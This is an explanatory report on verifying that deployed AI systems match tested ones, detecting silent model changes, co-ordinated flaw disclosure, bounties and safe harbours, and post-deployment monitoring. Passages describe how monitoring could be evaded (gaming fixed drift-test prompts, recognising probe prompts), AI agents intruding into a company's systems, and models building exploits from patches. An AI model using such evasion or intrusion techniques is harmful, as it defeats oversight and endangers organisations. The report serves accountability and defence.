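| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

Most providers publish real test results, but outsiders cannot confirm that the results apply to the system in use. A version number does not solve this, because the provider itself reports it and it might not cover the instructions and filters around the model.

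A model name that stays the same can mislead customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, but the system behind that name changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed the changes in its release notes, where attentive customers could follow them. Someone who tested deepseek-chat once and then relied on the name would have been using an outdated evaluation.

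OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are labels for families of models. Customers can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who wanted to repeat the tests could not be sure of testing the same model.

Anthropic is the one provider that names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is a cautious way to estimate danger, but customers cannot tell from it how the released version scored.

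One rater scored the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody else scored them independently, so small differences in rank mean little. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because a single counterexample would overturn it and the researchers searched for one. It covers only public evidence, so a provider may still keep excellent internal records.

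Hosting companies also add uncertainty. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Another, Replicate, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes whenever they do. An auditor still has to trust Replicate to report the hash honestly, but these two companies show that better records are practical.

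### Keeping a record of every change

A provider that wants its published information to stay accurate can follow five steps:

1. Give every snapshot a permanent identifier and never reuse it.
2. Publish a dated list of which snapshot each product name means, including the one behind the consumer chatbot.
3. Log changes to every part of the system, including instructions, filters, retrieval and routing.
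4. Decide in advance which changes require new tests, and link the results to the identifier.
5. Announce when a snapshot will retire, early enough for customers to test its replacement.

The identifier should cover the whole configuration. If the provider of the hospital's risk score changes only the recommended alarm threshold, "model 3.2" is still correct but no longer identifies what was tested. The provider could call the new combination "system 3.2.1" and give it its own results. An invented log for the score might look like this:

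| Date | Part changed | Change | New tests | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Display | Larger text | None | Log only |
| 9 March | Recommended threshold | From 70 to 75 | Declines caught fell from 60 to 54 per cent | Every hospital, 30 days before |
| 20 April | Data feed | Laboratory switched units and the software now converts them | Replayed 2,000 past cases, with identical scores | Log, and a note to technical staff |
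| 1 June | Model | Version 3.3 replaces 3.2 | Full evaluation | Every hospital, with a new system card |

The last column matters because a nurse who received notices about every entry would soon stop reading them. The log should be complete, but alerts about a change should go only to people whose decisions it could affect. The provider can describe a filter change in general terms if publishing the exact rule would help an attacker.

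Freezing the system is a poor alternative. It would keep the card accurate but leave known faults unrepaired, such as a broken data feed that a hospital depends on. Customers mainly need to be able to stay on a tested version for a while and to know when they will have to move off it.

A model's retirement date can differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A retirement notice should therefore name the service it covers. It should also allow a period when the old and new versions are both available, so that customers can compare their results on the same cases.

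### Deciding when to test again

Rules often require new disclosure after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. The European Commission's guidelines offer an indicative threshold based on computing power, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a chatbot's instructions uses almost no computing power and can still change its answers. They propose three triggers instead:

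| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or similar parts | Log and disclose it within a fixed period |

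The Claude Code episode suggests how these triggers would work together. A component trigger would have covered the new word limit on its first day, whatever the tests showed. A capability trigger might have missed it, because the loss was small and appeared in only one of the wider tests. The memory bug is the hardest case, because a component trigger would have logged the change the engineers believed they had made, which was to clear old reasoning once. A drift trigger would have caught the real effect only if its test prompts included sessions left idle for more than an hour.

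Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. Choosing real ones would be difficult, because a low limit would produce constant alarms and a high one would miss important changes. Providers could also optimise for any fixed set of test prompts. A company that knows the 500 prompts behind a drift trigger could keep its answers to them steady while the rest of the system changed. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders hold a private set, would make this harder but not impossible.

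Component triggers are less exposed to this problem because they depend on what the provider did, not on a score. They still require the provider to report changes honestly, though outsiders have some ways to check those reports.

### The ChatGPT study and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. In one task, the models were asked to reason step by step and then decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2.

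Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) rather than capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt). The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. When the critics tested 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

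The figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and they show that the March version was not just answering "prime" every time. The disagreement may be due to differences in how the composites were chosen. The critics had excluded numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most were divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could reject many of those easily.

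The revised study also supports the critics' main point. The June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. When the researchers left that instruction out, the gap between versions was much smaller (59.6 against 51.0 per cent). Most of the fall therefore came from a change in how the model responded to one kind of prompt.

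That did little to reassure anyone whose software relied on the prompt. AI as Normal Technology acknowledged that a change in behaviour can break a product just as a loss of ability can. The study does not show that OpenAI made a secret change, because the company had labelled both snapshots by date. But the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here", since developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways.

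### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider can look for a change by sending a system similar prompts on different days. Suppose a researcher draws 400 prompts at random from a large pool on Monday, and the chatbot refuses 40 of them. On Friday the researcher draws a fresh 400 from the same pool, and it refuses 68. The refusal rate has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. Across both days it is 108 out of 800, or 13.5 per cent, which gives

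z = (0.17 − 0.10) / √(0.135 × 0.865 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.9.

If the true refusal rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about four times in 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is about 2 to 12 percentage points. The researcher has good evidence that the chatbot refused this kind of prompt more often on Friday.

The researcher cannot tell from this result why the chatbot's refusals changed. The provider might have changed the model, the instructions or a filter, or a fault might have sent requests to the wrong server. The result also does not show that the chatbot got worse, because some of the new refusals may be ones that everyone would want. The provider might have announced the change, so the researcher should read its change log before accusing anyone.

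The calculation also assumes the researcher drew new prompts each day. If the researcher had used the same 400 prompts twice, the two sets of answers would be linked, and the right test would count only the prompts whose outcome changed. Someone who made this comparison every day for a year would also expect one or two results this extreme by chance.

Refusals are only one aspect of behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the API and several from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs. For a closed model, the reference can be the same API at an earlier date. Software then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or word fragment, and calculates

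distance = (average match within the reference answers) + (average match within the API answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups).

If both groups come from the same system, the three averages should be similar and the distance close to zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within the reference group, 14 within the API group and 11 between the groups. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To see whether 4 is unusual, the software shuffles the answers between the groups 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If only eight shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

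In simulations, the method detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The alterations included rounding the weights and adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. The method was much weaker at telling 32-bit arithmetic from 16-bit. It could also detect a model that the researchers had tuned on computer code when the prompts were Wikipedia passages to continue, so a test need not always target the exact behaviour that changed.

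Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) in the summer of 2024. Each was supposed to serve one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from the published model's, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Different answers are not always worse, though, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding task. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of four companies whose endpoints passed every test, but the researchers state that no provider saw the results before publication.

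A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on resellers of well-known models and warned that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study also have terms of service that restrict such testing or could discourage it.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights and none at OpenAI. The method works only where the API returns those probabilities, as 23 per cent of endpoints on one large marketplace did. A provider could also evade detection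 by recognising the test prompt.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. The method finds prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, so even a slight change in the model affects which one it tends to produce. Daily checks over 23 days found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints.

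*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that adds up the evidence from successive checks and declares a change only when the total passes a threshold, to limit false alarms from repeated tests. In controlled trials, the system caught most changes at the next check, but it took 18 checks to catch a small adjustment to how much the answers vary.

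None of these methods identifies the cause, so the provider has to confirm it. Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Lambda and Nebius, two hosting companies, told Chauvin and colleagues that they could not share details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Chauvin and colleagues did not have to ask about another change, which they had detected from the answers alone, because it matched an entry in Together AI's public change log. The company had recorded that on 29 January 2026 it began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

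## Handling flaws reported by outsiders

People outside a company often notice a fault before its own tests do, as Claude Code's users did. They need to know whom to tell, and the provider needs a way to check what they report and act on it. Each step of co-ordinated disclosure, the procedure used in computer security, guards against a different failure:

| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
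|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder tells the maker before telling the public | Attackers learning of the flaw before a fix exists |
| Acknowledgement | The maker confirms that it has the report | Reports that nobody reads, and finders who publish because nobody answered |
| Triage | The maker reproduces the flaw and ranks its severity | Staff working on trivial reports while a serious one waits |
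| Fix | The maker repairs the flaw and tests the repair | Repairs that fail or break something else |
| Agreed deadline | Both sides settle on a date for publication | A maker that delays indefinitely |
| Publication | They explain what went wrong and what users should do | Users who never install the fix, and other makers who repeat the mistake |

If the maker doesn't respond, the finder can turn to a co-ordinator, an independent body that puts the two sides in touch.

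### How flaws in AI systems differ

The procedure assumes that the maker can reproduce a flaw by following the finder's steps. A chatbot may give a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. If a flaw appears with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of missing it n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a flaw appears 14 per cent of the time, a provider that tries five times to reproduce it has a 47 per cent chance of missing it every time. Twenty attempts reduce that chance to 5 per cent. A provider that closes the report after five failed attempts will often dismiss a real flaw.

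Repairs are also less certain. A programmer can often correct the faulty line in ordinary software, but the provider of a chatbot may only be able to make a bad answer rarer, by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or adding a filter. If the provider then gets 50 correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive correct answers. A notice that the provider found no errors in 300 attempts is therefore more useful than a notice that the flaw is fixed.

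One flaw can also affect many companies when their models share a weakness or their products share a component. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced this open standard in 2024 to let AI assistants work with other computer systems. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, so the repairs fell to the makers of the separate products.

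Many AI flaws involve no intruder at all. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy, stated or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That covers biased rankings and bad medical advice as well as stolen data. Company policies are usually narrower. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent addressed AI flaws explicitly, and they accepted some kinds far more readily than others:

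| Kind of flaw | How often policies accepted it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals | 91% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Inputs designed to fool a model | 80% |
| Hidden instructions in text that a model reads | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Getting round a model's refusals | 27% |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 17% |

Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving these companies, most of which concerned content the systems produced. The policies therefore tend to exclude the failures the public encounters most often. They do so because every chatbot makes some false statements and a company could not pay for a report of each one, but companies can still read reports they do not pay for.

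### What a provider should set up

A provider should begin with a single contact point that accepts every kind of flaw, and let its staff sort the reports. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed or which one applied. OpenAI has several channels that can cover the same problem. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack under its reward programme and sends the fourth elsewhere. Anthropic's published policies give two addresses for reports that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards, one in the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 and another in the bounty rules of May 2026.

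The provider should then publish its scope, meaning which systems people may test and how, along with a promise not to punish those who keep to the rules. It also needs a severity scale with response times. The invented scale below borrows its longer deadlines from the ones Anthropic sets for other organisations' software:

| Severity | Example | First protective step | Latest publication |
|---|---|---|---|
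| Critical | Attackers are using the flaw, or people are already suffering serious harm | Same day: restrict the feature or switch it off | 7 days |
| High | Advice that could injure someone, or exposure of private records | 3 days: warn users or add a safeguard | 30 days |
| Moderate | Unfair or wrong results that people can usually reverse | 14 days | 45 days |
| Low | Errors that cause inconvenience | Next scheduled release | 45 days |

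Organizations can protect people from a flaw well before they fix it. For example, a hospital can tell nurses within hours to ignore a faulty risk score, even if retraining the model takes two months.

When a flaw may affect other companies, Anthropic asks the finder to report it to each one separately. In an older statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argued that developers should also disclose significant risks and remedies to each other. Sharing between developers is better for the finder, who may be a volunteer who doesn't know which models have the same flaw. Anthropic's bounty rules already allow it to pass report data to third parties when that helps fix a flaw.

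FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to remove the duplication. It takes the reporter through eight steps, from classifying the flaw to choosing who receives the report. The form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on the answers, of which only six are compulsory. Existing forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Reporters had wanted a short form and recipients a detailed one, so asking for more only when an earlier answer makes it relevant is a sensible compromise. FLARE-AI can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, co-ordinators and incident databases, or let the reporter download it and send it privately, but it can't make a company act on the report.

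The provider's last task is to publish a record of each confirmed flaw. The record should give the affected versions, the error rate before and after the repair, and the dates of the report and repair. It should appear in the system's change log, where customers can see whether a flaw affects the version they use.

### Writing a report that a provider can use

A reporter should first reproduce the problem in fresh conversations, because earlier messages can influence a chatbot's answers. The reporter should choose the number of attempts in advance and record every result, including the correct ones. A reporter who stops as soon as the failure rate looks high will overstate it.

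Testing should cause as little harm as possible. A reporter can, for example, use an invented patient instead of a real one, and should stop once there is enough evidence. Screenshots, exact wording and times are worth keeping. But a reporter must not copy or attach material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave guidance on this.

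Suppose a pharmacist notices that a pharmacy chain's chatbot has given too high a limit for a children's medicine. She asks the same question 50 more times and gets the wrong answer seven times, or 14 per cent. With so few failures, the simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable. The Wilson interval is better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.14, n = 50 and z = 1.96, it runs from 7 to 26 per cent. Her report might read:

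| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The chain's website assistant, version 2.4, used in Britain without an account; underlying model unknown |
| Problem | The assistant sometimes overstates the daily limit for a children's paracetamol syrup |
| Question | "My son is five. How many doses of this syrup can he have in 24 hours?" |
| Correct answer | Four, according to the product leaflet |
| Result | 7 of 50 answers said six, and 43 said four: 14 per cent wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 26) |
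| Method | 50 new conversations on 9 and 10 November 2026 with identical wording. I chose the number beforehand and left out the wrong answer that first alerted me |
| Possible harm | A parent could give one and a half times the maximum daily amount. I know of no injury |
| Others affected | Possibly other pharmacies that use the same model; I have not tested them |
| Evidence | Screenshots and times for all 50 answers attached |
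| Suggested first step | Show the leaflet's limit beside every answer about doses |
| Publication | I plan to warn parents publicly on 18 November and will include your response |

The rate applies only to this wording, and other parents will phrase the question differently. The chain can still use it to estimate how many parents are affected, because it knows how many ask similar questions, which the pharmacist does not. If 2,000 parents ask one each month, about 280 will get the wrong limit, with a plausible range of 140 to 520. That is a high-severity flaw on the scale above, and the chain should warn users within three days.

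The report includes the version, the access route and the country because developers told Longpre and colleagues they need these details to find the fault. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

### Bounties, safe harbours and contracts

A bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. It attracts skilled people who would otherwise have no reason to examine a company's product, but it also attracts weak reports. Anthropic therefore requires submitters to supply a working demonstration. It pays only for the first report that its staff can reproduce, makes one payment for several flaws with the same cause, and may close unproven reports written by an AI system.

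Payment also draws researchers towards the flaws a company chooses to reward. Anthropic's bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes hallucinations, so a report like the pharmacist's would go to a separate address for model problems. Researchers who live on bounties would have little reason to look for such faults. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, credited OpenAI, but not Anthropic, for disclosure about an AI bug bounty.

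Testers also need protection from the company they are testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows stated rules. IBM (2025) defines good-faith testing as accessing a system solely to examine a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety.

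Security researchers have had more of this protection than people who study a model's behaviour. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, the safe harbour is meant to extend similar protection to research on unintended behaviour and outputs.

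The value of a safe harbour depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, both sides should refer to common best practice in security research if they disagree. Anthropic leaves the decision to its own "sole determination". Its promise covers legal action but doesn't mention account bans, the threat that concerned Klyman and colleagues. One company's promise also can't stop another company from suing, which is a serious gap when the flaw is in a supplier's product.

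Ordinary terms of service create another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall identify six providers whose terms could deter outside testing, of which only Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, and could plausibly apply them to outside tests. Cohere also earned the highest percentage of available transparency points in the same study, so a company can publish a great deal and still reserve the right to stop others from checking it.

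These clauses have a legitimate purpose, since a rival could use a model's answers to train a copy. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An independent researcher who depends on the same access has much less bargaining power than OpenAI. On a strict reading, the pharmacist's 50 questions also count as a small benchmark.

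Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Requiring testers to disclose their methods is easy to defend because it lets others check the results. Excluding commercial testers would shut out many security firms, and notifying a provider before a test could allow it to treat the test requests differently. Requiring notice after the test but before publication would avoid that problem.

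### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. The two companies agree that the agents got in through other firms' business software, and disagree about much of the rest:

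| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents reach? | Pay details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights |
| How serious was it? | A wake-up call for American companies, because ordinary software could expose the most advanced ones | A real intrusion whose national security implications Cathedral overstated |
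| Did the testers behave properly? | Yes: they kept access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice | Not fully: they broke some bounty rules and did not disclose everything they had done |

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds details from an earlier Washington Post report. Anthropic said that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the suppliers' tools. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The company informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs.

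Part of the disagreement over scope is about where one company's systems end. Anthropic's February 2025 policy excludes systems that third parties own or run, even those under an Anthropic web address. An attacker would not respect that boundary, so a test that stops there can miss the easiest way in. But a supplier that never agreed to a test has its own customers to protect, and Anthropic cannot give permission on the supplier's behalf.

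The two sides may be applying different standards for access to data. Under the May 2026 rules, researchers must avoid reading any communications or data on Anthropic's systems unless the access is inadvertent. Cathedral's standard allows the minimum access needed to prove the point. A tester who opens one Slack message to show that messages are accessible could meet Cathedral's standard but break the May 2026 rules.

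The same rules forbid researchers from telling a third party about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. Cathedral would have needed that permission before The Washington Post reviewed its draft report.

Both companies had reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells security tools to businesses and government, and Anthropic was weeks away from its stock market debut. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better even though the risk is common. His opinion supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw but doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. A complete log of the agents' actions, which both companies could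 compare with their own records, would help settle that. Keeping such a log would be a reasonable condition for any test that uses autonomous agents.

### Publishing early or waiting

Delay protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and AI is shortening that period. Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in other organisations' software, and says that independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. It has therefore cut its deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027, as Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains:

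| Interval | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| From report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to a co-ordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| From patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Target for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the software's maintainer is making progress. In a dispute over severity, Anthropic will generally defer to the maintainer unless it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

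Some maintainers also see reasons to publish flaws quickly. In a post on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, one maintainer pointed out that people now use chatbots to find flaws and write fixes. If the chatbots' operators train on those conversations, other users might find the same flaws more easily. The maintainer asked whether shorter periods of secrecy would reduce that risk. Early publication also lets affected users protect themselves and can push a maker that has ignored a private report to act, as it did with MySpace.

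The best argument for delaying publication is that a deadline doesn't give a project more people to fix its flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 97, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The patched share had risen from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of flaws without a known patch had also risen, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of these projects depend on volunteers, and publishing a flaw they have had no time to fix helps attackers more than users.

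Users also need time to install a patch, because attackers can study it to learn what it repairs. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that in Anthropic's tests, its Mythos Preview model completed eight attacks this way before any device would have installed the patch automatically. Microsoft's automatic update service takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of registered devices. Faster installation would help more than withholding technical details after a patch, which may still stop less capable attackers but offers little protection against someone with a strong model.

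In the Model Context Protocol case, makers had fixed all five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, while many of the dozens it had reported privately remained unfixed. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, but researchers often publish only once a fix exists, so the fixes may have led to the publicity instead. The firm also showed that a finder can warn of unpatched flaws without explaining how to use them, as it did when it spoke to a journalist.

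It is usually best to tell users which versions are at risk and what to do as soon as they can act on it, but to withhold details that would help an attacker until there is a fix or a set deadline passes. The deadline should bind providers too. Anthropic gives other organisations 30 days for a serious flaw, but its bounty rules set no date by which it must let a researcher publish a flaw in its own systems. Anthropic refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines and promises only to acknowledge a report within three business days and make its best efforts after that.

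The pharmacist has no attacker to worry about, and parents need the correct limit now. Her week's notice gives the chain time to check her figures and correct the page. If the chain confirms the error on the first day, she has no reason to wait out the rest of the week.

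## Monitoring a system in use

The pharmacist found the wrong dose limit because she happened to see an answer about a medicine she knew. A provider that relies on such luck will miss many faults, so it also has to look for them for as long as people use the system. There is little agreement on how to do this. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held three workshops with people from government, industry and universities. Participants complained of a lack of standards and said it was often unclear what to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The NIST work records expert opinion and does not test any method, but it gives a good list of what to decide when planning monitoring.

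### Writing a monitoring plan

A provider and its deployers can write a plan in six steps:

1. Name the harms that the system could cause.
2. Choose a measure for each harm.
3. Set a baseline, which is the value of the measure while the system works acceptably.
4. Fix thresholds, and decide what to do when the measure crosses each one.
5. Give each measure an owner who has the authority to act.
6. Review the plan on set dates and after any material change to the system.

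The harms come first because teams otherwise tend to measure whatever their software already records. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching only where there is light. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories that can serve as a checklist: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. How people interact with the system came up more often in the workshops than in the literature, so they suggest it is relatively underexplored.

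Companies can easily make it look as if someone is responsible for an AI system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that they point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the conditions for stepping in, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened.

An invented plan for the hospital's risk score might look like this, for a group of hospitals that together score 2,000 patients a week:

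| What could go wrong | Measure | Baseline | Thresholds and actions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift: the score relies on old blood results | Median delay on each ward, daily | 40 minutes | 2 hours: warn nurses on screen. 4 hours: switch the score off on that ward | Hospital data manager |
| Output drift: too many or too few alarms | Alarms per 100 patients, weekly | 5.8 | Below 4.2 or above 7.4: investigate within two days | Provider's monitoring lead |
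| Lost accuracy: the score misses more declines | Share of declines missed, quarterly | 40% | 45%: review the missed cases. 50%: suspend the score | Medical director |
| Group differences: older patients fare even worse | Gap in missed declines between age groups, quarterly | 20 points | 30 points: set a lower alarm threshold for older patients | Provider's clinical lead |
| Complaints: staff or patients report a fault | Reports per 1,000 patients, monthly | 2 | 4: interview staff. Any serious harm: review the same day | Patient safety nurse |
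| Misuse: staff check low-scoring patients less often | Share of scheduled checks missed, monthly audit | 3% | 6%: retrain staff and repeat the audit in two weeks | Head nurse |

Input and output drift give the earliest warning because they can be measured before patients' outcomes are known. Input drift can worsen overall results even if the model performs as well as before within each group of patients. In the invented test of the score, 35 per cent of patients were 75 or over. If that share rose to 50 per cent while each age group's rates of decline and of missed declines stayed the same, the score would miss 43 per cent of all declines, up from 40 per cent.

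Drift does not prove harm, though. Half the usual number of alarms could mean a broken data feed or a healthier group of patients, so the first action in that row is to investigate. A problem can also arise without visible drift. A new treatment might change which patients decline while their recorded ages and blood results look the same as before, and only the accuracy measure would reveal it.

Differences between groups take longer to measure because each group has fewer cases. Suppose a small hospital records 20 declines in each age group and finds the expected gap of 20 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −10 to 50, so the hospital could not tell which group fared worse. It should not conclude that the groups fare equally well, but it could pool its figures with other hospitals or wait for more cases.

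Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of faults. Rao and colleagues' participants expected people to ignore automatic surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. Some people do not complain because reporting takes too long or they do not know they can. A hospital could correct for some of this by asking ten randomly chosen nurses each month whether the score had misled them. If complaints fell but the nurses described as many problems as before, staff would probably have given up reporting.

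### What the EU's rules require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider uses the data to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, it must also study how the AI system interacts with others.

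The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of its technical documentation. The article specifies no measures, thresholds or frequency. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for listed uses such as hiring and credit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the date. A medical device maker that already has a monitoring plan under device law may add the missing elements to it if the result protects people equally well.

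According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The quality of a hospital's monitoring depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If these don't mention recording declines, the provider won't have the data it needs to calculate how many declines the score missed.

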